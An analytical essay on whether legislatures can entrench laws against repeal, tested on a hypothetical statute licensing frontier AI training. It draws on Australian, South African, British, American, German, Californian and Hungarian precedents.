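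The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised a deeper problem about rules that govern their own amendment. Suppose 67 members use the fifth clause to lower its threshold from two-thirds to 60 percent. The new rule derives its validity from the old one, yet the two contradict each other, and the conclusion of a sound argument cannot contradict its premises. Ross concluded in a 1969 article that an amending clause cannot be the highest rule in a legal system. He said there must be an unwritten norm above it that requires people to obey the authority the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

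Peter Suber, an American philosopher, agreed that there was a contradiction but rejected the proposed solution. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), he pointed out that legal systems regularly amend their own amending clauses. He argued that the amended clauses become law because people accept them, even if they don't follow logically from the old rules.

Passing the fifth clause raises the same puzzle, since a legislature would be using its power to decide by simple majority to remove that power. Ross's unwritten norm might allow this, and the acceptance Suber describes might validate it, but the clause can't create either one. In practice, a court has to decide whether the clause is valid.

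### Manner and form in the courts

The leading case comes from New South Wales. In 1929 its conservative government feared that a future Labor government would abolish the state's upper house, the Legislative Council. Queensland had abolished its own in 1922, although voters had rejected the idea in a referendum five years earlier. The New South Wales Parliament therefore passed an act, by an ordinary majority, adding section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. Under section 7A, no bill to abolish the Council could go to the Governor for assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. The same rule applied to any bill to repeal section 7A itself, an arrangement known as double entrenchment.

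Labor won the next election under Jack Lang. The law firm Allens, which acted for his opponents, recounts that he wanted to spend on public works and suspend interest payments to Britain during the Depression, while most other politicians favored austerity. Both houses then tried the two-step escape, passing one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, according to the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931). They did not hold a referendum on either bill.

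Members of the Council sued, and in December 1930 the state's Supreme Court ordered the government not to present the bills for assent. The High Court upheld the order by three to two. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, agreed in *Attorney-General (N.S.W.) v. Trethowan* (1932). A later Labor government did hold the referendum, in 1961, but lost it, and the Legislative Council still exists.

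But the New South Wales Parliament relied on a higher law to bind its successors. As Loveland notes in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, the ruling rested on section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute. Section 5 let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they followed whatever "manner and form" the law required at the time. The New South Wales Parliament therefore had to follow its own earlier rule.

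The precedent also applies only to certain kinds of law. Australia replaced section 5 with a similar rule in 1986, and both cover only state laws about the constitution, powers or procedure of the state's parliament. A bill to end AI licensing is not such a law, so the fifth clause would probably fail even in New South Wales.

South Africa's *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) concerned the voting rights of Coloured people (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) in the Cape Province. Under the South Africa Act, the British statute of 1909 that served as the country's constitution, Parliament could remove those rights, or change the requirements for removing them, only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all members agreed. In 1951 the National Party government moved Coloured voters to a separate roll by simple majorities of the two houses sitting separately.

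The country's highest court unanimously struck down the law. It accepted that the South African Parliament had been sovereign since 1931, but reasoned that a court must first decide what counts as Parliament. For this purpose, Parliament meant the two houses sitting together and voting by two-thirds. The special procedure therefore defined the legislature rather than limiting it, which answers Dicey's worry about a sovereign restricting itself.

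The government eventually prevailed. Parliament first appointed itself a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges, but the judges struck that down too. In 1955 the government enlarged the court to eleven judges for constitutional cases and the Senate from 48 members to 89, and filled the new places with people it expected to be loyal. In 1956 a joint sitting reached the two-thirds majority, and the enlarged court upheld the result with one dissent. The entrenched clause had held for five years. A legislature that wants a two-thirds rule to last longer must also stop a simple majority from adding seats.

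The question arose for the United Kingdom's own Parliament in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), which the House of Lords decided. Supporters of fox hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which the Commons had passed without the Lords' consent by relying on a 1949 act that cut the Lords' power to delay bills from two years to one. They argued that the 1949 act was invalid because it had itself passed without the Lords' consent, under a 1911 act.

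All nine judges rejected the challenge. The decision established only that Parliament can create an easier way to make law, which does not help the Example Act. Some of the judges' other remarks are more relevant, though they were not needed for the decision. Lord Steyn suggested that Parliament could redefine itself for a specific purpose, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses. Baroness Hale thought that if Parliament could redefine itself "downwards", it might well be able to do so "upwards" too. Lord Hope, however, repeated that no Parliament can bind its successors.

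The 1911 act does not let the Commons extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years without the Lords. Some of the judges also considered whether the Commons could use the 1911 procedure to delete that exception, and then extend its own term. Several said it could not, although Lord Bingham, the senior judge on the panel, thought it could. Such remarks do not bind later courts, but they show that at least some British judges no longer treat the orthodox rule as beyond argument.

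### The American rule

American courts adopted the English rule but made an exception for completed bargains. In 1795 Georgia sold about 35 million acres, in what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to land companies that had bribed nearly every legislator who voted for the sale. A new legislature cancelled the sale the following year. The companies had already begun reselling the land. A later buyer, Robert Fletcher, sued his seller, John Peck.

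In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal any general law passed by an earlier one. But he held that Georgia could not take back land it had sold, because the sale was a contract the state had already carried out and the land now belonged to people who had bought it innocently. Marshall relied partly on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states to impair contracts but does not apply to Congress. The Example Act is general legislation, so under Marshall's reasoning a later legislature can repeal it.

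Calling a statute "permanent" does not prevent a later legislature from changing it. An Ohio statute "permanently established" Canfield as a county seat, and a later legislature moved the seat elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) that every legislature has the same power over public matters as its predecessors.

Congress used similar wording when it "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park. It later approved a fire station on part of the land, and nearby owners sued. The Court sided with the government in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) and observed that one Congress does not impose its will on later ones. Posner and Vermeule note that the Court decided the case mainly on a strained reading of the statute, so *Newton* is the firmer precedent.

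### Posner and Vermeule against their critics

Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that judges reject entrenchment, but argue that judges should change their minds because nobody has produced a good reason for the rule against it. They think entrenchment lets a government make promises that people can rely on. A lender will charge a government less interest if a later majority cannot easily repudiate the debt. Similarly, a frontier developer might be more willing to build a secure data center if it expected the license requirement to last. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, later made an economic case based on the cost of moving from one law to another.

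*Retrenchment on Entrenchment* (Sterk 2003) and *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky 2003) replied to the essay the following year. Chemerinsky had already set out his main objections in a 1997 article with Catherine Fisk on the Senate filibuster: entrenchment weakens popular sovereignty, makes legislators less accountable and stops a legislature from adapting to new circumstances.

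Posner and Vermeule answer that a constitution does all of this too, so the objection would also count against constitutions. They admit that a constitution comes into force by a different procedure, but consider the difference minor. It matters a great deal for the Example Act, because the federal Constitution needs broad agreement before it can bind anyone, while the fifth clause would let 51 members impose a threshold of 67 on their successors. With such a clause, repealing Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required more House votes than the Act received when it passed.

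Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive on Blackstone's premise of equality. If every legislature may bind the next, all have formally equal power. They also compare entrenchment with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date. A sunset clause prevents a later legislature from keeping the law by doing nothing, and an entrenching clause prevents it from ending the law by majority vote. The comparison is incomplete, because a later majority of 51 can re-enact an expired law, whereas a majority of 55 cannot repeal the Example Act.

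Their best argument compares entrenchment with other ways one legislature constrains the next. Suppose a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It can ban them and entrench the ban, or it can replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority may find the gravel too expensive to remove, yet nobody says the gravel is unconstitutional. Levinson and Sachs (2015) similarly ask why courts police formal entrenchment but not functional entrenchment, in which a law lasts because repeal would be politically or practically difficult.

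One answer is that a later majority can remove gravel if it cares enough to pay, and the price is some indication of how much it cares. Under a two-thirds rule, 55 members cannot repeal the law, however determined they are. But the argument suggests that a legislature can do a lot to protect a law by making repeal expensive, without needing any court to recognize a special voting rule.

Critics also worry that a later legislature will know more than the earlier one and be unable to act on it. Posner and Vermeule reply that this problem is worse in some cases than others and has to be weighed against the benefits of commitment. That's reasonable, but the problem would be serious for the Example Act, because its compute threshold will need amending as training methods improve.

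Sterk is also concerned about interest groups. Posner and Vermeule argue that lobbyists might pay more to win an entrenched law but would then spend less on defending it, so total spending might not rise. This argument leaves out the question of which side would entrench its law first. If courts enforced entrenching clauses, a majority friendly to the AI companies could ban licensing and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Supporters of the Example Act can't assume that they would be the ones to use the new power. Another of Sterk's objections, that entrenchment is unfair to later generations, is part of the broader debate over whether binding successors is democratic.

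Sterk's most damaging criticism is about enforcement. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should strike down a law that breaches an entrenching clause. They say only that such a law would be illegal, and that a rule can be law even if no judge enforces it. Sterk considers their argument incoherent without a position on enforcement. That may be too harsh as philosophy, but it seems right for anyone drafting a safeguard. In New South Wales, a court order against presenting the two bills saved the Legislative Council. If no court would enforce the fifth clause, it would depend on the goodwill of the majority it was meant to restrain.

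### The Senate filibuster as a test

The closest thing to a working American example is the Senate's cloture rule, Rule XXII, which requires a supermajority to end debate, including debate on changes to the Senate's rules. Under Rule V, the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them as the rules provide. Posner and Vermeule treat the two rules together as a classic double entrenchment, and noted in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed it.

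Whether that makes the rule constitutional is a separate dispute. Josh Chafetz and Michael Gerhardt take opposite sides in *Is The Filibuster Constitutional?* Chafetz compares the rule to an imaginary one that requires a supermajority to unseat an incumbent senator, which nobody would tolerate. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, disputes the claim that scholars overwhelmingly agree with Chafetz, and lists Gerhardt and a former Senate parliamentarian among those who do not. Chemerinsky thought the rule was unconstitutional but doubted that the Senate itself would ever say so, according to Point of Order's *Professor Chemerinsky and Senate Precedent on Changing the Rules* (2012).

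When Democrats and later Republicans used the nuclear option for nominees, they reinterpreted Rule XXII without amending it, and no court intervened. Posner and Vermeule's strongest example therefore now counts partly against them, since double entrenchment twice failed to stop a determined majority.

### Requiring repeal by name

Courts are more likely to uphold a weaker clause. The Example Act could provide that no later law overrides it unless that law refers to it by name. A simple majority could still repeal the Act, but would have to do so openly rather than through a vague line in a thousand-page spending bill. The National Emergencies Act, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how federal agencies make rules), and the FRONTIER Act's provision on emergency orders all contain clauses of this type.

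Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment and favor it because an explicit repeal attracts attention. The protection is modest, though. The Supreme Court said in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress may override an earlier statute expressly or by implication, as it chooses. An express-repeal clause will influence a judge only when the judge is unsure what Congress meant. It would not have protected Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature replaced by name.

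### Can a license be a contract?

Posner and Vermeule ask why people who object to entrenchment accept government contracts, which also burden later legislatures. One answer comes from *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy thrifts (savings banks) to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called "supervisory goodwill" toward their legally required capital. Congress ended the practice in 1989, which left many thrifts short of the requirement, and three of them sued.

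The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's lead opinion explained that this did not bind Congress, because the government had promised to bear the cost of a change in the law rather than to leave the law unchanged. Congress was therefore free to change the capital rules and did not have to restore the old ones. The case rested on ordinary contract law. Posner and Vermeule attribute the result to the Contracts Clause, but that clause restrains only the states.

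*Winstar* thus protects a party's money but not the rule the party relied on. One of the three plaintiffs, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million, which is enough to seriously deter some legislatures but negligible for those with very large budgets.

An ordinary license is a permission, not a contract, and courts will not read it as a promise to keep the law unchanged unless the government says so unmistakably. Even a clear promise may not bind a later legislature if it concerns public safety or morals. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, and soon afterward it banned lotteries. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect the public.

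A contract cannot easily give a private company a veto over legislation either. South Australia agreed with a property developer that it would not change certain planning terms without the developer's consent, and its parliament ratified the agreement by statute. In *West Lakes v South Australia* (1980), the state's Supreme Court refused to treat the consent requirement as a manner-and-form requirement. The chief justice reasoned that requiring an outsider's permission gives away part of the lawmaking power, whereas a referendum or a special majority is a way of making law.

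The government could avoid these problems by copying *Winstar*, but that would reward developers for repeal, and they are the people most likely to lobby for it. Suppose each license for a frontier training run came with a contract that promised the developer $50 million if the legislature repealed the Example Act within ten years. With ten license holders, repeal within that time would cost the government $500 million, all of which would go to the developers.

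The contract could instead impose duties on the developer, such as a yearly outside audit in exchange for access to government computing power. Those duties would survive repeal of the Act because the developer would have agreed to them by contract. But the government would be the other party, and a government that disliked the audits could release the developer from them.

An auditing firm would be a better partner, since it would lose business if the audits ended. The government could give it a ten-year contract and would owe damages for cancelling early. Those damages would depend on the firm's lost profits, perhaps a few million dollars a year, not on the harm an unaudited model might do to everyone else.

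## Putting AI safeguards into a constitution or a voter initiative

The Example Act's fifth clause fails because the legislature that adopts it ranks no higher than the one that wants to repeal it. In New South Wales, the Legislative Council survived because a British statute ranked above both legislatures. Supporters of AI licensing could seek similar protection from a constitution or, in some American states, from a statute that voters pass themselves. The strength of that protection depends on how hard the higher law is to change, which ranges from almost impossible to fairly easy.

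### Article V and Prohibition

Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each chamber. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead ask for a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened. Either way, three-quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must ratify the amendment. The president cannot veto it.

The Democratic majority elected in November 2026 would fall short of the two-thirds vote needed in each chamber to propose an amendment, the same threshold as for overriding a veto. Even if Congress proposed one, 38 states would have to ratify it. Any thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 percent of the country's population. The Constitution has 27 amendments, and the last one proposed and ratified within the same generation dates from 1971.

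A licensing rule that cleared these hurdles would be very hard to repeal, because its opponents would have to clear them too. But the one time Americans put a major regulatory policy into the Constitution, it lasted less than 15 years. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors", and the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933.

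Prohibition had weakened well before then. New York abolished its own enforcement law in 1923. The Eighteenth Amendment did not define "intoxicating", so Congress did it by statute, setting the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. In March 1933 Congress raised the limit for beer to 3.2 percent, and Americans could legally buy beer in April, eight months before repeal. A constitutional amendment that required licenses for "frontier AI models" but left the definition to Congress would have the same weakness, because an ordinary majority could raise the compute threshold in the definition without amending the Constitution.

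### Germany's unamendable core

Under Article 79 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, most of the text is easier to amend than the US Constitution, but a small part cannot be amended. An amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber (currently 420 of 630), and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit (currently 46 of 69). It must expressly change the constitutional text, and there is no referendum. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949.

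A recent amendment to Germany's Basic Law shows that a coalition can use a two-thirds majority just before losing it. The Basic Law has strictly limited government borrowing since 2009. In the February 2025 election, parties outside the political center won enough seats to block any change to that limit. The center parties therefore recalled the outgoing Bundestag in March and relaxed the limit there, winning 512 votes when they needed 489. A coalition could do the same to protect an AI law before losing power, or to remove its protection.

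Germany has also protected its highest court from the kind of enlargement that South Africa's government carried out. Until December 2024, a simple majority in parliament could have changed the size of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, now fixes the number of judges at 16 and their terms at 12 years.

The third paragraph of Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their basic role in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the binding of government by law. The drafters remembered how the Weimar constitution had failed to protect itself. No majority can lawfully pass such an amendment, though the German people could still adopt a new constitution.

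Article 79 of the German constitution lists principles that cannot be amended, and AI licensing is not among them. The list comes from the original constitution, and scholars dispute whether later parliaments may add to it. Even if they may, adding AI licensing would be a bad idea, because Germans would have to replace their constitution to correct a clause that turned out to cover the wrong models.

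### State constitutions

American state constitutions are much easier to change. In every state except Delaware, voters must approve amendments that the legislature proposes, and 18 states also let citizens propose amendments by petition. California has amended its constitution more than 500 times since 1879. Its legislature can put an amendment on the ballot with a two-thirds vote in each house, and citizens can do so by petition. Either way, a simple majority of voters can adopt it.

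The low threshold that makes it realistic to put an AI safeguard into a state constitution also makes the safeguard easier to remove. In 2000, Florida voters approved an amendment requiring the state to build a high-speed rail network. Governor Jeb Bush opposed the project because of its cost, and in 2004 voters repealed the amendment before anyone had laid any track. Florida has since raised the threshold for new amendments to 60 percent of the vote.

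A legislative majority can't repeal a safeguard in a state constitution without persuading voters, and a campaign to abolish AI licensing would attract far more attention than a committee vote. The constitution offers less protection against companies that can afford to run such a campaign.

### How California protects initiative statutes

Californians can get much of this protection without amending their constitution by passing an initiative statute, a law that voters adopt directly at the ballot. In most states with initiatives, the legislature can later amend or repeal such a law, sometimes only after a waiting period or by a special majority. California's legislature can do so only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits changes without it (California Constitution, Article II, section 10(c)).

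If the Example Act were a California initiative statute with no amendment clause, the legislature could pass a repeal bill by simple majority, but the repeal would take effect only if voters approved it. The two-step escape, in which the legislature first deletes a protective clause, would not work because the protection comes from the state constitution, and changing that also takes a public vote.

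California's courts enforce the rule. In 1996 voters legalized medical marijuana through an initiative with no amendment clause. The legislature later limited how much a patient could possess. In *People v. Kelly* (2010), the state's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not use those limits to restrict the rights voters had granted.

An initiative can also allow some amendments and exclude others. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires many insurers to get a state commissioner's approval before they change their rates, so it resembles a licensing law more closely than most initiatives do. The legislature may amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to "further its purposes." When the legislature exempted one type of insurance from the rate rules, the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995). The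 court was willing to accept any reasonable argument that the exemption served the initiative's purposes, but it found none.

Proposition 103 is still in force after 38 years, which is encouraging for the Example Act. But it could be written without anticipating rapid technical change, and much of its practical effect depends on the elected commissioner. In December 2024, for example, the commissioner issued a regulation that let insurers use forward-looking computer models of wildfire risk to justify higher rates. The regulation may well have been sensible, since insurers were leaving the state, but the commissioner could issue it without a two-thirds vote or a referendum.

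Companies can use initiatives too. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other businesses spent $200 million on California's Proposition 22, according to the news organization CalMatters. The measure exempted them from a law that would have made them treat their drivers as employees. It also required a seven-eighths vote in each house for most amendments, so six of the state's 40 senators could block one. An AI company that disliked licensing could try to write a similar law.

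### The AI filings of 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, Californians had filed five proposed initiatives on AI, all of them statutes rather than constitutional amendments (Bonatesta, 2025, *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*). Two concerned children's use of chatbots rather than frontier AI as such, but their amendment clauses show how much the protection written into an AI law can vary.

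Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed a ballot initiative in October, just after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from certain chatbots. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* notes that the initiative reused much of the bill's language. OpenAI filed a competing initiative on December 5. It largely repeated SB 243, a law Newsom had already signed, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Each initiative provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would cancel the other, so a weaker law could have canceled a stricter one that a majority of voters had also approved.

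OpenAI's initiative allowed the legislature to amend it with a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature. Reports differ on how the Common Sense initiative could be amended. Bonatesta wrote in Ballotpedia that changes would need a legislative majority, the governor's signature and voter approval. Another Ballotpedia article described amendments "following voter approval" by a legislative majority and the governor, which seems to mean that voters would approve only the initiative itself. The second account is more plausible, because a clause requiring voter approval for every change would repeat California's default rule.

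If so, the stricter initiative was less protected from amendment. A simple majority could have amended the Common Sense rules, while OpenAI's version would have required a two-thirds vote to change duties that were mostly law already. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI's filing was manipulative and meant to block stronger rules. The company may have had other motives, but its amendment clause would have made stronger rules harder to pass.

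#### The merged measure

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their rival campaigns and backed a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot providers to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children, and pay for an independent audit every year. The state attorney general would have enforced these duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful ones.

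The filed text of the measure, California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), amends a chapter of the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary statute law. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* lists an official title ending in "Initiative statute" and a requirement of 546,651 signatures. CalMatters and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* wrongly described the measure as an amendment to the California Constitution, and CalMatters reported that it needed 874,641 signatures.

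Both signature figures are based on the votes cast for governor in the same election. An initiative statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of those votes, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. CalMatters apparently used the figure for an amendment.

The main objection to the measure was that it would be hard to update. Steve Padilla, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 243, welcomed the agreement between the two sponsors but wanted the legislature to handle the subject. He told CalMatters that amending the constitution would create "an unnecessarily high-bar to revise and update that law in the future." A constitutional amendment would have needed another public vote for every change, but the filed text let the legislature amend the law without one, with two-thirds of each house and the governor's signature, as long as the change was consistent with the measure's purposes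 and furthered them.

Padilla's objection still applies to a two-thirds rule. Fourteen senators or 27 Assembly members could have blocked an amendment, including one that strengthened the law. A critic named Bennett told the Los Angeles news site LAist, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two." Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in both houses in the 2025–26 session, so they could have met the threshold if they voted together. But a two-thirds rule gives little protection against a party that can meet it alone, and in Colorado the governing party replaced the AI Act.

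The merged measure never reached the ballot. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named for a California teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. Padilla wrote it with Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Like the initiative, it requires independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But SB 1119 is an ordinary statute, so a simple majority and the governor can weaken or strengthen it at any time.

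Padilla had argued that legislative hearings would give the wider public a say. The companies had a say too. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reported tense negotiations between OpenAI and the bill's authors, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also taking part. Her source would not say which points were most contentious. OpenAI then publicly supported the bill.

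*AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have filed 2,152 initiatives since 1911, of which 19 percent reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed. That means about one in 15 filed initiatives passed. But an initiative can lead to a law without passing, or even reaching the ballot, because its sponsors may withdraw it before the election, which gives legislators a reason to offer them a compromise.

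Sponsors who accept the compromise usually lose their protection from later amendment. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, withdrew a data privacy initiative after the legislature passed a similar statute. Business groups soon backed bills to narrow the statute. Mactaggart returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, which voters approved. It allows the legislature to amend the privacy law by simple majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. That clause avoids the problem Bennett described, because a bare majority can strengthen the law but needs a public vote to weaken it.

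#### The AI Safety Commission initiative

The initiative closest to the Example Act was number 25-0034. Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident, filed it on December 1, 2025, and revised it in January. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), companies would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have limited an expansion if a company's plan was inadequate. Officials expected the initiative to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on the companies.

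The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham 2026) plans for compute thresholds becoming outdated more carefully than most AI laws do. It would have used 10^26 operations only as one of several interim tests, for at most 150 days after the commission started work. The commission would then have set its own threshold, using measures such as exam results or the ability to work autonomously, and reviewed it at least once a year. It would also have had 90 days to update the threshold if AI systems showed capabilities well beyond what the current definition anticipated. In an emergency, four commissioners could have started an immediate review, but any resulting change would have lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal process.

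Under the amendment clause, the legislature could have amended the law to further its purposes by a two-thirds vote of each house. Any amendment that narrowed the law's coverage, weakened its enforcement or reduced the commission's authority would also have needed voter approval. Halving a fine, for example, would have required both the two-thirds vote and a public vote.

The protection restricted only the legislature. A commission with unsympathetic members could have set the threshold so high that few companies qualified, without a legislative or public vote. The filed text let people "subject to this Act" challenge the threshold in court as arbitrary, which included companies but might not have included a citizen who thought the threshold too lax. Residents could sue over continuing violations, but a company that the definition no longer covered would not be violating the Act.

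California cleared the initiative for signature gathering on February 5, 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, so Californians never voted on whether to entrench a licensing system for frontier AI.

| Law or proposal | What the legislature would need to weaken it | What it would need to strengthen it |
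|---|---|---|
| Initiative statute with no amendment clause | Simple majority and voters | Simple majority and voters |
| Proposition 24 (privacy, 2020) | Simple majority and voters | Simple majority |
| Merged chatbot measure | Simple majority and voters | Two-thirds |
| AI Safety Commission initiative | Two-thirds and voters, on the most natural reading | Two-thirds |
| Adam's Law | Simple majority | Simple majority |

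The governor's signature is also part of the normal procedure in each case. For an AI law, the design in Proposition 24 looks best, since new dangers are likely to require quick changes. But it leaves judges to decide which changes count as strengthening. If a legislature replaced a compute threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities, the law might cover some new models and stop covering some old ones, and a court would have to decide whether the change furthered the law's purpose.

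### Do high thresholds work?

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that national constitutions written since 1789 generally lasted longer if they were easier to amend. This is probably because politicians who cannot amend a constitution to deal with a new problem have more reason to replace or ignore it. Half of the constitutions studied lasted no longer than about 19 years, and only about a fifth lasted 50 years.

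These figures describe whole constitutions, so they do not show how long a single clause would last. An easily amended constitution may survive because politicians keep removing clauses they dislike, and a licensing clause could be one of them. Countries also differ in wealth and political stability, which affect how long their constitutions last regardless of the amendment rule. The study still gives reason not to assume that the highest threshold gives the best protection.

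In a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton went further and asked whether the amendment rule matters at all. Researchers had ranked constitutions by how difficult their formal procedures were, but the rankings were often inconsistent with one another and poor at predicting how often countries amended their constitutions. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude about whether changing the constitution is normal. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and this predicted the amendment rate better than the formal rules did.

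Countries with fairly similar amendment rules can amend their constitutions at very different rates. Germany and Japan both require two-thirds majorities in two chambers, although Japan also requires a referendum. Germany amends its constitution often, while Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution. The referendum cannot explain this by itself, because Japan's parliament has never sent an amendment to the voters. Australian voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposed amendments to their national constitution, while Californians have approved hundreds to their state constitution.

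Past amendments are an imperfect measure of culture, because frequent amendment may reflect a long and detailed text that needs regular repair, or lasting political conditions that have little to do with attitudes. But the cause may not matter much to someone choosing where to put an AI safeguard. A clause in the US Constitution would be protected by both the formal amendment rule and the rarity of amendments, while one in California's constitution would be in a document that voters expect to change at almost every election.

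### Hungary's cardinal laws

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and 263 of 386 seats, slightly more than two-thirds. Under the existing rules, that was enough to write a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect in 2012. The new constitution required a two-thirds vote of the members present to pass or amend "cardinal laws" on a long list of subjects. Hungary already had laws that needed a two-thirds vote, but the new list added subjects such as the basic rules of taxation and pensions.

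The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticized the list in 2011. It accepted special majorities for a few basic institutions, such as the courts, but warned that elections would matter less if a new government could not change ordinary economic and social policy. AI licensing is closer to economic policy than to the structure of the courts, so the warning would apply to an entrenched Example Act.

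The two-thirds rule did not restrain Fidesz while the party held a two-thirds majority. In 2014 it won about 45 percent of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for two-thirds. A new electoral law, itself a cardinal law, favored the largest party by adding a district winner's surplus votes to the party's national total. Under this system, a party could satisfy the rule with less than half the vote and then hold its successors to it, even though people usually defend supermajority rules as requiring broad agreement.

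Fidesz also appointed officials for long terms, including nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for constitutional judges. A Budget Council can refuse to approve the national budget, and if parliament fails to pass one by the end of March, the president can call a new election. A government with only a simple majority would have had to work with these officials and within laws it could not amend.

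In April 2026 the opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz with a little over half the vote. The electoral system that had helped Fidesz entrench its policies gave Tisza more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend every cardinal law and the Fundamental Law without Fidesz. If Tisza had won 120 seats, it could have formed a government but would have needed at least 13 votes from its opponents to change a cardinal law. Magyar also called on the president and other senior officials from the Orbán era to resign.

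Supporters of AI licensing would presumably use entrenchment for better purposes than Fidesz did, but a court cannot apply a two-thirds rule only to policies with good purposes. Hungary also shows how much the strength of such a rule depends on the electoral system. A two-thirds threshold is much harder to meet in a parliament with six evenly matched parties than in one where the winner regularly takes two-thirds of the seats.

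### Which parts of the Example Act could be constitutional text?

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the first clause is the worst candidate for a constitution. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After ten years, developers could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with about 10^23, a thousandth of the threshold, and they would not need a license. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would let more companies train models above 10^26, and they would all need licenses, even though some of their models would no longer be unusually dangerous.

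A number written into a constitution can remain there long after it is outdated. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, still guarantees a jury in certain civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. Inflation has done little harm in that case because it only extends the right to more people, but an outdated compute threshold could leave a dangerous model unregulated.

A constitution could instead impose a general duty. Since 1994, Article 20a of the German Basic Law has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, out of responsibility toward future generations. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court relied partly on this article when it held that the country's climate law lacked an adequate plan for emissions after 2030. Parliament adopted stricter targets within months, but in 2024 it loosened the law by dropping binding yearly targets for individual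 sectors such as transport. A constitutional duty to prevent AI catastrophes might similarly force a legislature to act, but it would leave the legislature much freedom to choose weak measures and might not require licensing.

A ban is easier to write into a constitution than a license requirement. Austria passed a constitutional law in 1999 that forbids nuclear power plants. The law needs no technical threshold because everyone can tell whether someone is building a plant, and no agency has to decide which plants are safe enough. A license requirement is harder to protect this way because it has to let some projects through, so its value depends on how an official tells the acceptable ones from the others.

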